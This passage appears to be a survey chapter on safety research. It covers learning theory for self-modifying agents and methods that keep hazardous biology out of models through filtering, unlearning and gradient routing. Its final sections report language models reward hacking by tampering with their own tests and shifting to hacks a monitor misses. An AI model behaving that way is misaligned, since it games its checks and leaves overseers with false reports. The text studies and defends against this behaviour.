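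Depth helps an agent both collect good data and learn from it. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by training a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. The researchers attribute the deep network's advantage in learning to greater expressivity, but the experiment can't show that a shallow network is unable to represent the better policy, because training may just find that policy more easily in a deep network.

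### Good features that still require too many trials

An agent can have a nearly perfect representation and still be unable to learn from a practical amount of experience. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They assumed that the agent knows d features whose weighted sum predicts the value of every action to within an error δ, but that it has to learn the weights. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible.

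Their example is a corridor that keeps forking. After 20 forks there are about a million possible endpoints, and only one has a reward. The agent may have a complete map, so it knows exactly how the environment responds to its actions, but the map doesn't show where the reward is. The agent therefore has to try about half a million endpoints on average.

A designer can easily construct good features for this problem by giving every position a random direction in about 6,000 dimensions. As in superposition, these directions are nearly at right angles, with overlaps below 0.1. Among the positions after a given number of forks, only one is on the winning path. If the weights equal that position's direction, the prediction is 1 for that position and between −0.1 and 0.1 for all the others. But the agent can't find these weights without finding the reward, because the random directions don't depend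 on where the reward is.

In general, the number of trials needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps H once the error δ is of order √(H/d). This is true even if the features predict the values of every policy to within this error, and it extends to neural networks, since they can compute weighted sums. The number of trials can also grow exponentially when the features identify the best action exactly and with a clear margin.

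Stronger assumptions make learning efficient:

- **Exact values.** Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that an agent can learn from a reasonable number of trials if the features predict the best values exactly and the environment has no randomness. This excludes the forking corridor, because features that work exactly for every possible location of the reward would need a separate dimension for each endpoint.
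- **Small errors and free restarts.** Lattimore and Szepesvári showed later in 2019 that approximate features are enough if the errors are below roughly the threshold in Du and colleagues' theorem, the features work for all policies, and the agent can restart from any state.
- **Useful starting points or demonstrations.** An agent can also learn efficiently if it starts from states that a good policy would visit, or if an expert shows it what to do.

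The goal-reaching agents had an easier task in one respect, because their input included the goal. The forking corridor is a worst case, and most real tasks give some indication of progress before the end. Still, the theorem shows that designers can't tell from the accuracy of an agent's features alone whether it will learn quickly.

### Agents that enlarge their own models

An agent that can change its own architecture might give itself too much capacity. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, analyse this risk using a standard definition of learnability from finite samples. A family of models is learnable if, for any ε and δ above zero, some number of examples is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose error is within ε of the lowest in the family. The same number must be enough whatever distribution the examples come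 from.

For yes-or-no questions, a family is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, then for every m there is a set of 2m inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose the labels are chosen at random and the agent sees m examples drawn from the set. At least half the inputs remain unseen, and their labels could be anything, so the agent gets half of those wrong on average. Its expected error is at least 25%, even though the family contains a perfect model. Since this is true for every m, no fixed number of examples is enough.

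Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that learnability is preserved in a self-modifying agent if and only if the set of all models the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting changes has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version of the agent separately is not enough, because a single fixed model has a VC dimension of zero, but a collection of such models can produce every labelling.

One example is an agent that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and can raise the polynomial's degree. Each increase in degree enlarges the set of classifiers the agent can represent, while switching to a different optimiser leaves that set unchanged. With 100 different training inputs, a polynomial of degree 99 can fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit is no longer evidence that the agent has learned anything. Similarly, if a coding agent keeps adding tools and templates until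 its program passes a visible set of tests, passing may not be evidence that the program works beyond those tests.

The paper also proves that an agent will keep enlarging itself without limit if its objective rewards capacity for its own sake and it can always add more without fitting the data worse. Few designers would choose such an objective. An agent whose objective rewards only fit could also grow too large if nothing limits its size, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

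The proposed safeguard accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. Any new model must belong to a family that the designer fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K(m), a cap that depends on the number of training examples m. The new model must also beat the old one on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely error in the validation score of any model in the family, and τ is the improvement the designer wants. Each model's score could be off by ε, so if neither is off by more, a gap of 2ε + τ guarantees a real improvement of at least τ. If the agent starts with an error of 30%, the best possible is 10% and τ is 1 percentage point, it can make at most 20 changes.

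The cap is hard to apply to neural networks because worst-case bounds are so loose. With n validation examples, ε is roughly √(K/n), so a cap of 1,000 and an ε of 0.02 would require about 2.5 million examples, ignoring constants. A network that can fit any labels on its training set has a VC dimension at least as large as that set, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. Such networks often generalise well anyway, as Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge. They reasonably argue that a self-modifying agent shouldn't rely on this continuing through repeated changes, but they have no evidence about when it would stop.

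Any real agent also has finite memory. If its model must fit in B bits, it can reach at most 2^B models, and their VC dimension is at most B. Capacity therefore stays finite, and the practical danger is that it grows faster than the data. A designer could limit this growth without calculating a VC dimension, for example by capping memory and testing every change on fresh data.

The guarantee also requires that the agent can't weaken the safeguard and that the data comes independently from one fixed distribution. Reinforcement learning violates the second requirement, because each change to the agent's policy changes the data it collects.

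## Keeping a chosen ability out of a model

Continued training can also give a model abilities that its developers deliberately left out. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and keep training them, and the developers can't recall the copies. One of the developers' main worries is knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They want a model that lacks this knowledge but keeps the related biology and chemistry that students and doctors need. The theorems about what capable agents must know don't rule out such a model, since few ordinary goals depend on knowing how to make a weapon.

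### Absent and suppressed knowledge

A model may fail to answer a question because the knowledge is absent from its weights, or because training has suppressed knowledge that the weights still hold. Refusal training, which teaches a finished model to decline certain requests, suppresses knowledge. So do most unlearning methods, which adjust a finished model's weights to make it fail on a topic. RMU, a common unlearning method, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction while keeping its activations on other text roughly unchanged.

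A model that never learned a subject can score as low on a test as one whose knowledge was suppressed, so researchers also compare how much further training each needs to perform well. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made this comparison using models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. When they used RMU to suppress biology in a model that had learned it, further training on 13 million tokens of biology text brought its prediction error back to that of an untreated model. A model trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment needed 92 million tokens to reach the same level. The full training set had about 137 million tokens of biology, so the filtered model was mostly learning the subject for the first time.

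Suppressed knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. The method quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on unrelated articles. Models that had never seen the hazardous material learned none of it from the same articles.

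### Filtering documents

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove the documents that teach it before training starts. Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter has to use little computation per document. O'Brien and colleagues filtered in two stages. The first used a blocklist of specialist terms that a language model had extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers on sensitive areas of biology. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents screened the rest and removed those it classified as hazardous. The whole procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

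They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with the last 50 billion drawn from a selection richer in science and instructions. For some versions, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage.

They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but is itself harmless. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A second version presents each option separately, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability given the question. The last column of the table averages four tests of general knowledge and common sense.

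| Filter | Multiple choice | Options rated separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score 25%, so filtering brought the score on the second test down to chance, with almost no loss of general ability. On ordinary multiple choice, it removed at most half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may be skill at multiple-choice tests, since it disappears when the model can't compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it got half of the original questions right, so it had learned fairly little. The same filter might leave more behind in a stronger model.

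The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. This is about 0.05% of the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is not much in absolute terms. They expect the main obstacle to relearning to be getting good data, which is expensive to produce even for a harmless benchmark.

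The researchers also tried adding false documents about the filtered topics, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Filtering single tokens

A mostly harmless document can contain a few sentences that teach a model something unwanted. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either let such passages through or remove a lot of useful text with them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the related subject they wanted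 to preserve.

The researchers tested two ways of filtering medical tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. To label the tokens, the researchers used medical-topic features that a sparse autoencoder found in an existing language model, then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did when both reduced medical ability by the same amount.

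Filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford measured this by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as a filtered one. To match the largest filtered model, an unfiltered one would need about a thirtieth of the training computation with document filtering and a seven-thousandth with token removal. Computation in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of model size, so a seven-thousandth corresponds to a model with about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the exact figure seems to depend on extrapolation.

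Other tests support the general result. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of them gave answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on those in other subjects.

The best classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove anything that looks even slightly medical can offset part of the damage. This also discards useful text, but a large enough model can learn the permitted subjects from what is left. At any given size, though, stricter filtering made the models worse at everything. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a very capable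 model might learn the subject from the few examples the filter misses.

After refusal training, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford's explanation for how a model can learn to refuse medical questions without medical knowledge is that it only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Consistent with this, probes were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models, so a developer couldn't easily make such a model treat two withheld topics differently.

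### Training against the unwanted subject

Filtering removes text about a subject from the training data, but the model keeps whatever it learns about that subject from the remaining text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression while the model was still learning everything else. They removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and kept the most medical quarter of these as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the negative examples, which changes the model's weights to make its predictions of those examples worse.

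The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models whose training data had already been filtered by document.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
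| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With suppression, the largest model needed about 20 times as much text to relearn the knowledge as it did with document filtering alone. The trend with size is less certain, because Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model per setting and used weaker suppression for the largest. Filtering alone keeps more knowledge out as models grow, but larger models relearned it no more slowly than small ones.

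The side effects were modest. In the largest model, suppression raised the prediction error on general text by only 0.01 compared with no filtering. It raised the error on the correct answers to biology exam questions by 0.59, while document filtering raised it by 0.44 and token filtering by 1.01. On medical questions, suppression raised the error by 4.09.

These results show that a model can be slower to learn medicine than one trained without the medical documents, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Medical error before retraining is an even worse guide. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and in one experiment Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share them. Medical error at the end of training was then far higher than with separate averages, but nearly all of the difference vanished within the first few steps of retraining. Sharing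 the averages also severely damaged the model's performance on biology.

If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from it as usual, and suppression helps only if its effect extends beyond the documents it is applied to. If the classifier wrongly marks a useful document as highly medical, the model trains against that document instead of learning from it. Glarou and Jaggi didn't test how much worse the results get with a less accurate classifier.

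### Giving a subject its own weights

Developers can let a model learn a subject in a part of the network that they later delete, instead of withholding the subject. Cloud and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as gradient routing, which limits the weights each training example can change. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking.

In their Wikipedia experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in every layer for biology. They then divided the training text into three groups.

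| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For biology text, the model makes predictions and calculates gradients as usual, but before the update the training program sets the gradients to zero for all weights except the reserved ones. For other text, the program switches off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. It did this for only a tenth of the non-biology text and treated the rest as unlabelled. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

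This method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missed labels. If a filter's classifier misses a biology article, the model learns biology from it. With masking, the reserved weights already specialise in biology, so the missed article should mostly change those weights, an effect researchers call absorption. The developer later deletes the reserved weights.

To measure this leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the weights set aside for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

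They examined the gradients and found that unlabelled Spanish text did change the reserved weights much more than English text. But it changed the other weights almost as much as English did, which is hard to reconcile with so little leakage. The direction of the changes may matter more than their size.

They compared masking on Wikipedia with a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For the same error on general topics, masking left a higher error on biology than either filter. It also preserved more of the related subjects than the strict filter did, probably because articles on medicine contain a lot of biology, which masking can direct to the reserved weights without discarding the rest of the article.

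Masking slowed general learning by about 5% to 6%, measured in computation. Retraining the model to its original level in biology took 92 million tokens, the same as after the strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million needed after the weak filter. These models were far too small for tests of dangerous abilities, so the evidence is limited to prediction error. Biology also made up nearly 4% of the training text, probably a much larger share than hazardous material does in practice.

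A single training run produces two models, one with the reserved weights and one without. A developer could give the complete model to vetted medical researchers and release the other to everyone else.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Selective gradient masking must start at the beginning of training, so it can't be used on a model that has already learned the hazardous material. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted it to three existing mixture-of-experts models with about 26 to 35 billion parameters or more. These models already divide much of their storage into experts that a developer can remove.

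Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer. Each is a copy of an existing expert that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text, and REX scales down the original. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the old ones and can't pass through the new ones. The router also learns to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining weights.

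The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%. "Fine-tuning" means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which Jin and colleagues had removed life-science material.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
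| The same model after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the experts attached, then removed | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

The new experts do hold hazardous knowledge. Returning them to the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and removing the same number of randomly chosen experts from Intern-S2 had almost no effect. But much of the knowledge stayed in the other weights, where RMU only suppressed it. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their pre-RMU scores, so fine-tuning reversed the suppression but not the removal of the experts.

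The paper's headline result, a rise to only 42.8% on Qwen3.5, applies to a developer who fine-tunes with the new experts attached and removes them before release. During fine-tuning, the router can send related text to those experts, so removing them also removes what they learned from it. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the experts, so the 63.0% figure is more relevant after release. It is still well below the 78.3% for RMU alone.

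The measured loss of general ability depends on which versions of a model are compared. Removing the experts changed Qwen3.5's score on the MMLU exams by less than 3 points, according to the paper. But the finished Qwen3.5 scored 5.2 points lower than the original model, and the other two finished models scored 4.0 and 5.6 points lower than their originals. The ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of these losses. Developers hope to keep this neighbouring knowledge, but the loss was substantial on Intern-S2, where the finished model answered 68.2% of the questions in those subjects correctly, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone.

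Cybersecurity was easier to separate. The finished models scored 26% to 29% on the equivalent test, down from 51% to 59%, and lost at most 2.4 points on MMLU. Fine-tuning raised the cybersecurity scores to only about 36%.

### Removing an unintended behaviour

Developers can also apply gradient routing to behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to reward hack, which means earning a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend, such as by tampering with the test that checks its work. Developers can use a monitor to flag such attempts and then penalise the model for them, but this also encourages the model to hack in ways the monitor misses.

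Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor only to decide which weights an attempt may change. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two sets of neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to delete. If the monitor flags an attempt, only the deletable neurons learn from it, at double strength; otherwise both sets learn. The model also trains on separate tasks that can't be hacked, with the deletable neurons switched off, so that the kept neurons learn to work without them.

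Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in a number puzzle where the model returns both its solution and the test that checks it. The monitor caught only one of three kinds of hack. With a penalty, the model gave up that kind but used another in about 26% of its attempts, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the complete model hacked in up to 38% of attempts. After they deleted the second set of neurons, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero. In a version of the puzzle where hacking was impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

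Absorption may not be why it worked. The complete model already got high rewards from the kind of hack the monitor caught, so training put little pressure on it to discover the others, and they never became common in training. Ward and colleagues also didn't find the clear separation between gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, but only a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it didn't cheat on any of 99 new tasks, while a model trained only on honest recordings cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, models trained with most of the methods rarely cheated, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. They trained only one model per method, and refusing to follow instructions isn't always desirable.

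The method can also remove useful skills, because honest attempts change both sets of neurons. In six simple environments with a model of 135 million parameters, it reduced hacking more than any alternative, but a penalty often led to better performance on the intended task. If the complete model stops making honest attempts, there is nothing useful left to learn from. Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often developers would need this method.

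### What removal leaves open

A model can use a fact it hasn't stored if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract, because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards held up in every test. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient masking to be vulnerable to supplied information too. Filtering therefore gives little protection against easily found information when a model has access to a search engine, although a person could find that information without the model.

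A capable model might also infer what its training data omits. Suppose a developer removes every document stating that the left door is locked, but leaves one saying that locked doors have red signs and another saying that the left door's sign is red. A filter would flag neither document, but a model could infer from the two that the left door is locked. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects medical knowledge, but the text that contributes most to a medical ability may not look medical. The filtering experiments used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters and mostly tested short answers, so they provide little evidence about models that reason at length. According to Rathi and Radford, a model that has to reason its way to a hazardous answer at least writes more text for a monitor to inspect.

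How long filtering delays relearning is very uncertain. Estimates range from 0.1 million tokens for Glarou and Jaggi's largest model to 85 million for Shilov and colleagues' weakly filtered one, and O'Brien and colleagues' models were still resisting relearning at 300 million. The studies used different subjects, models and training settings, and they measured different things. Prediction error on medical papers probably falls quickly as a model picks up their style and common vocabulary, while answering questions about specific facts requires the facts themselves. Question answering is more relevant for judging risk, but it is still far from a test of whether someone could use the model to do harm.

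All of these methods need examples that a classifier or monitor can pick out. They work best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that they don't work for general tendencies that require no specialised knowledge, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. Earlier studies had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues tested one set of models trained on text filtered in this way, and found that the filtering didn't consistently help the models resist retraining either. Abilities such as planning and persuasion are even harder to isolate, because a model can learn them from novels, news reports, computer code and many other sources that developers want to keep.
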